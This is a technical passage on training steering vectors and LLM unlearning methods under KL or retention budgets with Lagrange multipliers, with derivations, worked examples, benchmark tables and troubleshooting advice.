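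The inequality holds for a single prompt and token if *a* and *L* are correct there. Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 activations, using the median for *a* and the 95th percentile for *L*. About half of all prompts therefore have a higher *a* than the formula assumes. If a prompt's *a* is twice the median and curvature is negligible, the bound on its KL is four times the budget. Using a high percentile for *a* as well would be more careful.

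The derivation also considers a change to the activation at only one position. During generation, steering adds the vector at every new token, and the later layers draw on all the earlier steered tokens. The inequality doesn't cover that accumulated effect.

The true KL was probably well above the budget on at least some tokens. At ε = 0.001, the permitted shift in the logits has a length of 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens can change by at most 9%. Yet on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut the average output of a seven-billion-parameter model by 61%, from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Such small changes in the odds seem unlikely to shorten the output that much. When Azizi and colleagues varied the strength for this model, accuracy began to fall near the value they had computed. The formula gave a good strength in this case, but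 that is weak evidence that it enforced the budget.

In other cases, the bound can be far too strict. A vector that raises all 128,000 logits in a vocabulary by 1 leaves every probability unchanged, but the bound on its KL is 32,000 nats. The formula works best as a first guess, which the trainer then corrects by measuring the KL.

### What rescaling cannot change

Rescaling changes the length of a vector and leaves its direction alone. Luo and colleagues give a formula for the effect that a direction *v* achieves at a fixed small KL of κ:

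$$\text{effect} \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v \cdot q}{\sqrt{v^\top G\, v}}.$$

As before, *q* lists the benefit per unit along each coordinate, and the matrix *G* measures how sensitive the model's predictions are. The length of *v* cancels out, so two vectors rescaled to the same budget can still differ greatly in benefit if they point in different directions.

In a two-coordinate example, suppose the gain is *q*·*u* with *q* = (2, 1), and the KL is ½(16*u*₁² + *u*₂²). The first coordinate brings twice the benefit of the second, but the predictions are 16 times as sensitive to it. Training without a retain loss follows *q* and produces a vector in the direction (2, 1). Rescaling that vector to a KL of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.28. Stopping the run at a KL of 0.1 gives the same result, because the run moves in that direction throughout. Training under the budget would turn the vector towards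 (1, 8) and achieve a gain of 0.50 at the same KL.

Constraints also change the direction of updates in unlearning. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives the single step of limited length that forgets as much as possible while improving retention by a set amount. If plain gradient ascent on the forget data already improves retention enough, it is the best step. Otherwise, the best step combines the part of the forget gradient orthogonal to the retain gradient with enough descent on the retain loss to reach the required improvement. Shortening a gradient-ascent step that harms retention would not meet this requirement, because a shorter step in the same direction still harms retention.

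Rescaling works much better on a vector trained with a KL penalty. For small steps, λ affects only the length of the solution, so a run at any moderate λ that reaches its minimum gives the right direction, (1, 8) in the example. The trainer can then rescale the vector to the budget and lose nothing, even if her λ was far off. For larger steps, the best direction depends on the budget, so a rescaled vector may perform worse than one trained at the budget limit.

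## Training under a budget with a Lagrange multiplier

To get the best intervention at a budget ε, a trainer needs the retain weight λ that brings the retain loss to ε. She can find it in a single run, without a sweep, by raising λ while the retain loss is above ε and lowering it while the loss is below ε. A weight adjusted this way is called a Lagrange multiplier. Adaptive KL control, an earlier related method in reinforcement learning, adjusts the weight on a KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target.

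### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The method combines the target loss, the retain loss and the budget in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose the trainer picks θ and an opponent then picks λ to make the total as high as possible. If the retain loss exceeds ε, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make the total arbitrarily large by raising λ. If the retain loss is within the budget, the opponent's best choice makes the second term zero, so the total equals the target loss. To get the lowest total, the trainer must therefore minimise the target loss while keeping the retain loss within the budget, which is the original constrained problem.

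In practice, training alternates between a small step for θ and a small step for λ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\big(\nabla L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\big),$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The first step is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum with the current λ. The second is the dual update, with step size η. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is $L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon$, so the dual update is gradient ascent on λ. The maximum with zero prevents a negative weight, which would reward damage. Ramirez and colleagues point out that if η is zero, λ never changes and the method is a weighted sum again. On two small tasks, they measured an overhead of 5.2% and 1.6% per run, which is small because training computes the retain loss anyway.

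The multiplier comes to rest only if the retain loss equals ε, or if λ is zero and the retain loss is below ε. This condition is called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\big(L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*) - \varepsilon\big) = 0.$$

In the one-number model with *g* = 2, *F* = 4 and a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the multiplier λ converges to 2.24, the same weight that the formula gave. Its final value is the rate at which the target loss would fall as the budget ε increased. At 2.24, raising ε by 0.01 nats would lower the target loss by about 0.022. If λ ends at zero, the budget does not raise the target loss, and if λ never stops growing, the budget may be impossible to meet.

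### Five updates by hand

Suppose the original model has a retain loss of 1.00 and the trainer sets ε = 1.10, with η = 0.5 and λ starting at 1. The retain losses below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Retain loss | Excess over budget | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 1.30 | +0.20 | +0.100 | 1.075 |
| 3 | 1.40 | +0.30 | +0.150 | 1.225 |
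| 4 | 1.15 | +0.05 | +0.025 | 1.250 |
| 5 | 1.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 | 1.225 |

At step 4, λ still rises although the retain loss has dropped sharply, because the loss is still over budget. The retain loss is 1.05 at both the first and the last step, but λ is 0.975 after the first and 1.225 after the last, because it depends on all the past violations, not just the current one. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the standard update to integral control in engineering, where the correction grows with the accumulated error.

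As long as λ never hits zero, its final value is its starting value plus η times the sum of all the excesses. In the table, the excesses add up to 0.45, and λ rises by half of that, 0.225. This sum helps in judging a dual step size. If λ must climb from zero to 2.24 and η is 0.5, the excesses have to add up to about 4.5 nats, for example 100 steps at 0.045 nats over budget. If η is 0.01, they have to add up to 224 nats, so a run of 1,000 steps would have to exceed a budget of 0.1 nats by an average of 0.22 nats per step.

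The penalty also still applies when the retain loss is within the budget, as long as λ is positive. Entesari and colleagues write in the unlearning paper that their method can completely ignore the conflict between the two losses once the retain loss is below its limit, but this is true only after λ has fallen to zero. If the retain loss in the table stayed at 1.05, λ would take another 49 steps to reach zero.

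### When the multiplier leads to the right model

In the constrained problem, the opponent picks λ after seeing θ. The dual problem reverses this order, so the opponent picks the λ that makes the Lagrangian's lowest value over θ as high as possible. The resulting value can't exceed the lowest target loss within the budget, because the Lagrangian's second term is zero or negative for any model within the budget. The difference between these two values is the duality gap.

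The gap is zero if both losses are convex and at least one θ has a retain loss strictly below ε. With a KL budget, the original model meets the second condition for any positive ε, since its KL is zero. No θ meets it at ε = 0, because KL can't be negative. In the one-number model, the weight $g/\sqrt{2\varepsilon F}$ grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no finite multiplier can enforce a budget of zero.

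Convexity is much harder to get. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and so is KL divergence with the original distribution as its first argument. A steering vector added after the last normalisation changes the logits linearly, so training it with these losses is a convex problem and the guarantee holds. The guarantee doesn't extend to vectors added at earlier layers or to training the model's weights.

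The earlier example of three models shows what can go wrong. Model A had a target loss of 0 and a retain loss of 1, B had 0.6 and 0.6, and C had 1 and 0. With a retain budget of 0.6, B is the best choice because it has the lowest target loss of the models within budget. But the Lagrangian is lowest at A when λ is below 1 and at C when λ is above 1. If training reaches A, the retain loss is over budget, so λ rises past 1. Training then moves to C, which is well under budget, and λ falls again. If the run spends 60% of its time at A and 40% at C, the average retain loss is exactly 0.6, although neither model has that loss. The maximum of the dual problem is 0.4 and B's target loss is 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.2.

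Ramirez and colleagues give the smooth example of minimising cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below ε. Every fixed weight leads to one end of the interval or the other, and the plain alternating updates don't converge. With damped updates of the multiplier, they recovered the correct solution at every limit they tried. A multiplier can therefore reach points that no weighted sum can, though doing so may take more than the basic update.

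Entesari and colleagues accept that their guarantee may not hold for a neural network, but argue that modern models are flexible enough to come close. This argument has some theoretical support, but Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, note that a known bound on the duality gap requires a richly parametrised network and may fail for small ones. They also use a two-parameter network to construct a problem on which their own method and several leading ones never satisfy the constraint, and can stay arbitrarily far from satisfying it. The flexibility argument is probably weaker for steering vectors, which have a few thousand parameters, than for unlearning.

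Even a zero duality gap doesn't ensure that training finds the solution. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that the gap is zero for a form of unlearning in image generators, despite non-convex constraints, but leaves open whether its algorithm converges.

### Unlearning under a retention limit

Entesari and colleagues call their unlearning method primal-dual unlearning (PDU). It uses cross-entropy as the retain loss and limits that loss to (1 + α) times its value for the original model.

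Full dual ascent would minimise the Lagrangian over θ before every update of λ, which takes far too much compute for a language model. PDU approximates this minimisation only once, by training the model at a fixed starting weight λ₀ for a number of warm-up epochs. After that, it takes one gradient step and one dual update per batch. The warm-up is therefore an ordinary weighted-sum run, and a poor λ₀ can leave the model far over budget when the dual updates begin.

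PDU also replaces the forget loss. For each token of a forgotten answer, the new loss compares the highest logit with the average of all *V* logits:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_{t,k} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_{t,k}\Big)^2\right].$$

Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower bound. It is zero when all logits are equal, which means the model gives every token the same probability. The margin inside the bracket also limits how confident the model can be. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a margin of 10 caps each token's probability at 15%, and a margin of 5 caps it at 0.12%.

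An entropy loss has the same minimum, but its gradient becomes tiny near that minimum. If one logit is a small amount *m* above the rest, the gradient on that logit has a size of about *m*/*V* under the entropy loss and about 2*m* under the squared margin. The squared margin's gradient also shrinks to zero as the logits level out, but it stays large enough to be useful for much longer.

Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on the version of TOFU in which the model must forget 20 of 200 fictitious authors. The table gives model utility first and forget success second, both from 0 to 1. Forget success combines the probability of the forgotten answers, their overlap with the model's replies, and TOFU's "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities of true and false answers. RMU is one of the stronger baselines.

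| Model | Original | Retrained | RMU | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.595, 0.194 | 0.590, 0.691 | 0.570, 0.689 | 0.602, 0.740 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.660, 0.083 | 0.645, 0.694 | 0.644, 0.561 | 0.680, 0.914 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.628, 0.013 | 0.649, 0.693 | 0.657, 0.900 | 0.725, 0.960 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.638, 0.034 | 0.642, 0.670 | 0.633, 0.630 | 0.602, 0.933 |

PDU had the highest forget success of all the methods on every model, and the highest utility on the three Llama models, where it exceeded the original model's utility. One of the PDU paper's criticisms of weighted sums is that they needlessly push the retain loss down, but PDU does the same while λ is positive.

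PDU also forgot far more than the retrained models, which never saw the forgotten authors and score about 0.69. Entesari and colleagues warn against forgetting too much, but a retention budget doesn't prevent it, because training keeps lowering the forget loss for as long as the budget allows. The excess forgetting also made the text less fluent, with an automated judge scoring fluency on Llama-3.2-3B at 7.8 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for the original model. Entesari and colleagues attribute the drop to incoherent replies about the forgotten authors and report that fluency elsewhere did not suffer.

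A trainer who worries about excessive forgetting can swap the roles of the two losses. *SAUL* (2026) sets a required level of forgetting and minimises the retain loss subject to it. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) also constrains forgetting on TOFU, but separately for each example. With separate limits, good results on most examples can't make up for a few that are hard to forget. Four constraints on each of the 400 forgotten questions require 1,600 multipliers, which a second network can predict from the model's internal representation of the question.

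PDU did less well on MUSE's news articles. On Llama-2-7B, it had the lowest overlap with forgotten answers of all the unlearning methods, at 0.290, but also the lowest overlap with retained ones, at 0.397. GradDiff's overlaps were 0.331 and 0.482. On Llama-2-13B, GradDiff did better than PDU on both measures (0.287 against 0.289 on forgotten answers, 0.488 against 0.452 on retained ones) and on all four of the judge's scores.

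These results are weak evidence for the multiplier itself. PDU uses a new forget loss as well as a limit, and the main comparison doesn't include that forget loss with a fixed weight. Every baseline also ran at λ = 1, regardless of the scale of its losses.

### Repairing a steering vector under two limits

Li and Kasneci use multipliers to repair steering vectors that make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Their method, CAST, starts from an existing vector *v* and learns a direction *r* of length 1 to remove from it:

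$$v^* = v - r\,r^\top v.$$

It then rescales *v*\* to the length of *v*. The target loss here measures safety, and the steering effect is one of the things to preserve.

Refusals tend to begin with a small set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "sorry". For this set *R*, they take the corresponding part of the KL divergence:

$$D_R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t \in R} p(t)\,\big[\log p(t) - \log q(t)\big].$$

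Let $p_0$ be the unsteered model's next-token distribution, $p_v$ the distribution with the original vector, and $p_*$ the distribution with the corrected one. Averaged over prompts and token positions, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,D_R(p_0 \,\|\, p_*),$$

$$L_{\text{effect}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steering}}\,\text{KL}(p_* \,\|\, p_v),$$

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\,D_R(p_* \,\|\, p_0).$$

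Training minimises the safety loss while keeping the effect loss at or below $\varepsilon_e$ and the refusal loss at or below $\varepsilon_f$. Each limit has its own multiplier:

$$\lambda_e \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_e + \eta(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e)\big),$$

$$\lambda_f \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_f + \eta(L_{\text{refusal}} - \varepsilon_f)\big).$$

Li and Kasneci set $\varepsilon_f$ to zero. $D_R$ can fall below this limit because it covers only some of the tokens, whereas a full KL divergence is never negative. If a single refusal token has a probability of 0.5 in the unsteered model and 0.4 in the corrected one, it contributes 0.4 × log 0.8, or −0.089, to the refusal loss. Because contributions can be negative, fewer refusals on some benign prompts can offset extra refusals on others.

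On Qwen2.5-14B, the two multipliers behaved much as complementary slackness suggests. The effect loss was well within its limit at first, so $\lambda_e$ fell. As training reduced the steering effect to improve safety, the effect loss reached its limit and $\lambda_e$ rose again. The refusal loss started above its limit, so $\lambda_f$ rose, which brought the loss within the limit in about 150 steps.

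They tested vectors for three behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) under seven attack scenarios, three of which were not used in training. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
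| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

CAST made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The corrected vectors' steering effect averaged 105% of the original on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama-3.1-8B and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B.

The lower figure for Qwen2.5-14B may be partly because they enforced the limit at the training strength, which was a quarter of the test strength on this model and half on the other two. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B both had a limit of 0.003 nats, but by the quadratic rule for small steps, that would allow about 0.048 nats at test strength on Qwen2.5-14B and only about 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B.

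To see whether both limits were necessary, they removed each in turn for the corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B. All values are changes from the unsteered model. Attack success and false refusals are in percentage points, and the steering effect is in points on a 0-to-10 scale.

| Variant | Attack success | Steering effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
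| Both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| No false-refusal limit | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
| No effect limit | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Without limits, training reduced attack success by only another 2.3 points, while the model refused about half of the harmless requests. The limits matter, but this experiment compares them only with having no limits, so it can't show that a multiplier works better than two well-chosen fixed weights.

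False refusals rose by 9.8 points without the effect limit, even though the false-refusal limit was still in place. That limit applied to the first four tokens of replies to the training prompts, at half the test strength, and a limit on this proxy may not limit false refusals themselves. The original vector's −1.80 is uncertain, because the main results give −5.60 for what appears to be the same vector and test. If −5.60 is right, the correction added 3.8 points of false refusals.

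### The case for limits over weights

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement must be met, a trainer should start from the constrained problem, partly because a suitable penalty weight is hard to find. On a small classification task, they required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as dual step sizes, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. The other five step sizes were so small that the multiplier rose too slowly, as expected when each increase is the step size times the excess.

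They concede that a finer grid might have contained a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. A trainer running a sweep would look there next, so it is fairer to compare the number of runs, one with the multiplier and several with the sweep, than to count the sweep as a failure. In another of their examples, bisection took seven full training runs to find a weight that removed half of a network's parameters.

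They also argue that a budget makes trainers more accountable. A trainer who lowers λ relaxes the requirement, but this can look like routine tuning. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 nats openly changes the requirement, and a reader can check whether the model meets the stated limit.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty can be the better choice for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. KL on retain prompts is such a proxy, so their case for constraints is weaker for a trainer who picks ε arbitrarily than for one who has calibrated it against a benchmark. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data. The second problem affects penalties too.

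No one seems to have replied directly to their paper, but many practitioners evidently remain unconvinced. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that constrained algorithms are rarely used to train networks, because constrained problems of that size are much harder. The failures that Bosák and colleagues report give some support to this caution.

### What remains to tune

Li and Kasneci write that a trainer has to specify only the tolerances before training and that the multipliers then adapt automatically. Their own settings show that more tuning was involved. They chose the effect tolerance $\varepsilon_e$ empirically, as the smallest value that brought safety back close to the unsteered level while keeping the steering effect. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B, they compared three values:

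| Effect tolerance (nats) | Change in attack success | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
| 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
| 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

By their own rule, 0.001 would have been enough here, but the main experiments on this model used 0.003. This is a sweep over ε instead of λ. Values of ε are easier to interpret, but a trainer who doesn't know her limit in advance still has to train several times.

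The same thing happens when researchers train models to be both helpful and harmless. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets its cost limit at 1.495 because that value gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its adaptive run took only 20 steps, but started from a model already trained at a fixed λ of 2.

The multipliers add settings to tune. Li and Kasneci tuned the dual step size and both starting weights for each model to keep training stable. The dual step size was 0.025 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. The starting value of $\lambda_e$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.4.

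These starting values probably had a lasting influence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the effect tolerance was 0.005. Since KL can't be negative, $\lambda_e$ could fall by at most 0.025 × 0.005 = 0.000125 per step, so falling from 0.15 to zero would have taken at least 1,200 steps. Training lasted roughly 600 steps (five passes over about 3,700 prompts in batches of 32). Even if the effect loss had been zero throughout, $\lambda_e$ would have ended at about half its starting value. Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting at zero because a nonzero value is as arbitrary as a penalty weight, although training can correct it.

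Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must keep its costs below a limit, have had the same difficulties. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that the multiplier's starting value affects the trade-off between safety and efficiency. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation and a low one slows convergence, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also found that results were sensitive to this rate. In unlearning, *BLADE* (2026) reports repeated oscillation with PDU's update.

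Some researchers use a sweep of fixed weights to set up the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. It then takes the largest weight up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of its unpenalised return, and uses it as both the multiplier's upper bound and its step size. The chosen weight ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments.

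The dual step size η must also change when the scale of a loss changes. If the trainer averages the retain loss over 100 tokens instead of summing it, the right λ becomes 100 times as large and each excess becomes 100 times as small, so η must be 10,000 times as large to give the same run. If she multiplies the target loss by 10, both λ and η must be 10 times as large.

A short pilot run can give a reasonable first guess for the dual step size η. The trainer estimates λ from the ratio of the gradient norms near the budget, as she would to centre a sweep, and decides how far and for how long the run may exceed the budget. If λ must rise from zero to about 2.24, and she can accept 100 steps at an average of 0.02 nats over budget, η should be 2.24/(100 × 0.02), or about 1.1. She can then repeat the run with η doubled. If the final retain loss or target loss changes noticeably, the first run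 had probably not converged, and its result still depends on η.

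## What to do when the multiplier oscillates or the budget is missed

Most problems with a Lagrange multiplier λ produce a recognisable pattern in the training log. A trainer should record λ and the retain loss at every step, and also measure the retain loss on a fixed set of prompts every few dozen steps.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| λ and the retain loss keep rising and falling, and the swings do not shrink | The dual step size is too large, or training jumps between two kinds of solution | Cut the dual step size to a quarter; if the swings persist, add a quadratic penalty |
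| λ climbs steadily while the retain loss stays above ε | The budget is infeasible | Train on the retain loss alone for a while; if it stays above ε, raise ε |
| λ stays at zero and the retain loss stays below ε | The budget is loose | Lower ε if the model shows too much damage; otherwise do nothing |
| λ jitters, or responds to a violation many steps late | Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the retain loss | Use larger retain batches |

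Some oscillation in λ is harmless. In the one-number model with *g* = 2, *F* = 4, a budget of 0.1 nats and a learning rate of 0.01, a dual step size above about 0.25 makes λ overshoot, but each swing is smaller than the last and λ still settles at 2.24. Swings that don't shrink are a problem. If a smaller dual step size slows them down but the retain loss still jumps between the same two levels, training is probably alternating between two kinds of solution, and reducing the step size further won't help. Such a run can end over budget, so the trainer should keep the best checkpoint within the budget, not the last one.

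A KL budget above zero can always be met, because the original model has zero KL divergence from itself, but a cross-entropy budget can be impossible to meet. If λ keeps climbing under a KL budget, a large early step may have moved the steering vector onto the plateau where the penalty has almost no gradient. In that case, restarting from the original model with a higher initial λ is better than raising ε. An upper limit on λ also helps, because a very large weight can destabilise training. A run that ends at this limit with the retain loss above ε has missed its budget.

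When λ stays at zero, the trainer should check the target loss. If it has levelled off, the intervention didn't need the whole budget. If it is still falling, a longer run would use more of the budget. If the model is visibly damaged even though λ stayed at zero, either ε is too high or the loss on the retain prompts doesn't reflect the damage.

Noise in the retain loss delays the response to a budget violation. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats between batches and the model is 0.05 nats over budget. The average excess takes 64 batches to reach two standard errors, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. Updating λ from a running average reduces the jitter but adds a further delay, which can itself cause oscillation. Larger batches reduce the noise without adding this delay, but they use more compute.

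### Adding a quadratic penalty

In the earlier example, settings A, B and C had target and retain losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), and training under a budget of 0.6 jumped between A and C instead of settling at B. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations of the budget:

$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max(0,\; L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)^2.$$

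| Setting | Retain loss minus budget | λ = 0.5, no penalty | λ = 1.5, no penalty | λ = 0.5, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With the penalty, B has the lowest score. Its retain loss equals the budget, so λ stays at 0.5 and the jumping stops. If ρ is below 5, the penalty is too weak, and A still scores lower than B at λ = 0.5.

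When the model is over budget, the gradient of the retain loss has an effective weight of λ + ρ × violation. At A, that is 0.5 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.5. The extra weight appears and disappears as soon as the model crosses the budget, whereas λ responds only to the accumulated violations. It also damps ordinary swings. But if ρ is too high, the gradient steps themselves become unstable, which happens at a ρ of about 240 in the one-number model.

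The standard form of the augmented Lagrangian for a limit of this kind replaces both retain terms with

$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big).$$

The two forms agree when the model is over budget. Under budget, the standard form limits how much a model can gain by reducing the retain loss further. At λ = 0.5, C scores 0.99 under the standard form and 0.7 under the simpler one. With ρ = 10, B wins for any λ up to 2.8 under the standard form, compared with 0.67 under the simpler one.

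### BLADE's repair steps and slow release

*BLADE* uses the simpler form for unlearning, together with several other changes. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices called LoRA adapters. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Set the budget. Average the model's own retain cross-entropy over three batches and multiply it by a constant to get ε.
2. Repair retention. Take three gradient steps on the retain loss alone.
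3. Forget. Take one smaller step on the augmented Lagrangian, with ρ = 0.1 and the retain loss measured on a fresh batch.
4. Update λ, which starts at 1. If the retain loss is over budget, raise λ by 0.1 times the excess. If it is under budget, lower λ by only 0.01 times the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the forget loss has nearly stopped changing.

The forget loss is a clamped entropy. Entropy, written *H*, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the *V* tokens in its vocabulary, and its maximum is log *V*. For *N* tokens in the forget set, the loss is

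$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; 0.7\log V - H(p_t)\big).$$

Once the prediction for a token reaches 70% of the maximum entropy, that token's loss and gradient are zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a prediction at this threshold is as uncertain as a uniform choice among about 3,800 tokens. By contrast, the forget loss in primal-dual unlearning (PDU) keeps raising the entropy until all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

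Decreasing λ slowly is meant to prevent the repeated violations that occur when λ falls as fast as it rises, but it also makes the method stricter than its stated budget. If the noise in the batch loss is roughly normal, the rises and falls in λ balance only when the true retain loss is about 0.9 standard deviations below ε. With a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the model would settle 0.18 nats under budget.

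The table compares BLADE with PDU and a model retrained without the forget data. Each score is the harmonic mean of retained ability and two measures of forgetting, so higher is better. The percentages are the share of TOFU's fictional authors that the model must forget.

| Test | BLADE | PDU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B, 1% | 0.808 | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B, 5% | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.676 |
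| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.677 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.656 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B, 5% | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.698 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.698 |
| MUSE Books, Llama-2-7B | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.739 |
| MUSE News, Llama-2-7B | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.660 |

BLADE scores highest in every TOFU test on the 1B model, while PDU narrowly wins two of the three on the 3B model. However, the retrained model scores lower than both methods throughout TOFU, so a method can raise its score by forgetting more than retraining would. On the 3B model with 1% of authors to forget, BLADE scores higher than PDU because it forgets more, even though it retains less. BLADE gives the forgotten answers a probability of 0.000 and has a utility of 0.654. PDU gives them a probability of 0.168, close to the retrained model's 0.179, and has a utility of 0.692.

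The result on MUSE Books is more convincing, because BLADE also retains much more (0.638 against 0.372). On MUSE News, PDU scores highest on the standard test, but its score falls to 0.005 when the forget set is four times as large. BLADE's score stays between 0.523 and 0.552 across larger forget sets and up to four successive rounds of unlearning.

PDU's retain loss kept oscillating on MUSE Books, where its dual step size was 1. That is ten times the rate at which BLADE raises λ, though the two rates are not directly comparable because the forget losses have different scales. *BLADE* lists only one dual step size for PDU on each benchmark, and a smaller one might have reduced the oscillation.

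### Which parts of BLADE matter

Removing parts of the method on MUSE Books, with one random seed, gave these scores:

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.823 |
| No repair steps | 0.819 |
| Entropy loss without the clamp | 0.780 |
| Forgetting in the inner loop, retention in the outer loop | 0.506 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.459 |
| No multiplier and no quadratic penalty | 0.233 |

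The repair steps make almost no difference here, although they consistently help on MUSE News. With the loops swapped, λ grows without limit because three forgetting steps in a row do more damage than the next outer step can repair. The training procedure causes this divergence, so raising ε would only hide the problem.

The large drop without the multiplier shows that the forgetting step needs a retain term, but not that the term needs an adaptive weight, since no variant in the table uses a fixed λ. The quadratic penalty probably contributes little, because with ρ = 0.1 a violation of 0.4 nats adds only 0.04 to the effective weight, while λ starts at 1.

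The sensitivity tests tried eight values for each of five settings on three benchmarks. Apart from one failure, the score varied by at most 0.045 on TOFU, 0.063 on KnowUndo (a benchmark for removing copyrighted and private text) and 0.07 on MUSE Books. One of the settings was the speed at which λ falls, and the values tested included the speed at which it rises. The scores therefore depend little on making λ fall more slowly than it rises, at least on these benchmarks.

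The one notable failure was a collapse in utility on MUSE Books at ρ = 0.5, which *BLADE* attributes to a penalty that overwhelms the retain signal. That explanation is hard to follow, because the penalty acts on the retain loss and should protect retention. Values up to ρ = 2 were also tested without another notable failure. The 120 runs are only enough for one per setting, so the collapse may have been an unstable run.

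*BLADE* sets the budget ε by multiplying the measured retain loss by 0.85 on TOFU and by 3.2 on MUSE and KnowUndo, although it describes the budget as needing no manual calibration across benchmarks. On TOFU, the model therefore has to end with a lower retain loss than it started with, while on MUSE its loss may more than triple. Varying the multiplier from 0.75 to 3.2 had little effect on the score in the tests. This is reassuring for someone who wants a good default, but it also makes ε a weak control for choosing a point on the frontier.

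### Constraining forgetting instead of retention

*SAUL* minimises the retain loss while requiring the forget set's cross-entropy to reach a threshold α. Its multiplier is a weight on forgetting:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - L_{\text{forget}})\big).$$

Once λ reaches zero, the method skips the forgetting step and trains only on the retain loss. A caption in *SAUL* describes forgetting as active only when the model violates the constraint, but the algorithm keeps forgetting until λ reaches zero. On MUSE Books, λ starts at 1 and μ is 0.0003. If the forget loss exceeded its threshold by 10, forgetting would continue for over 330 more steps.

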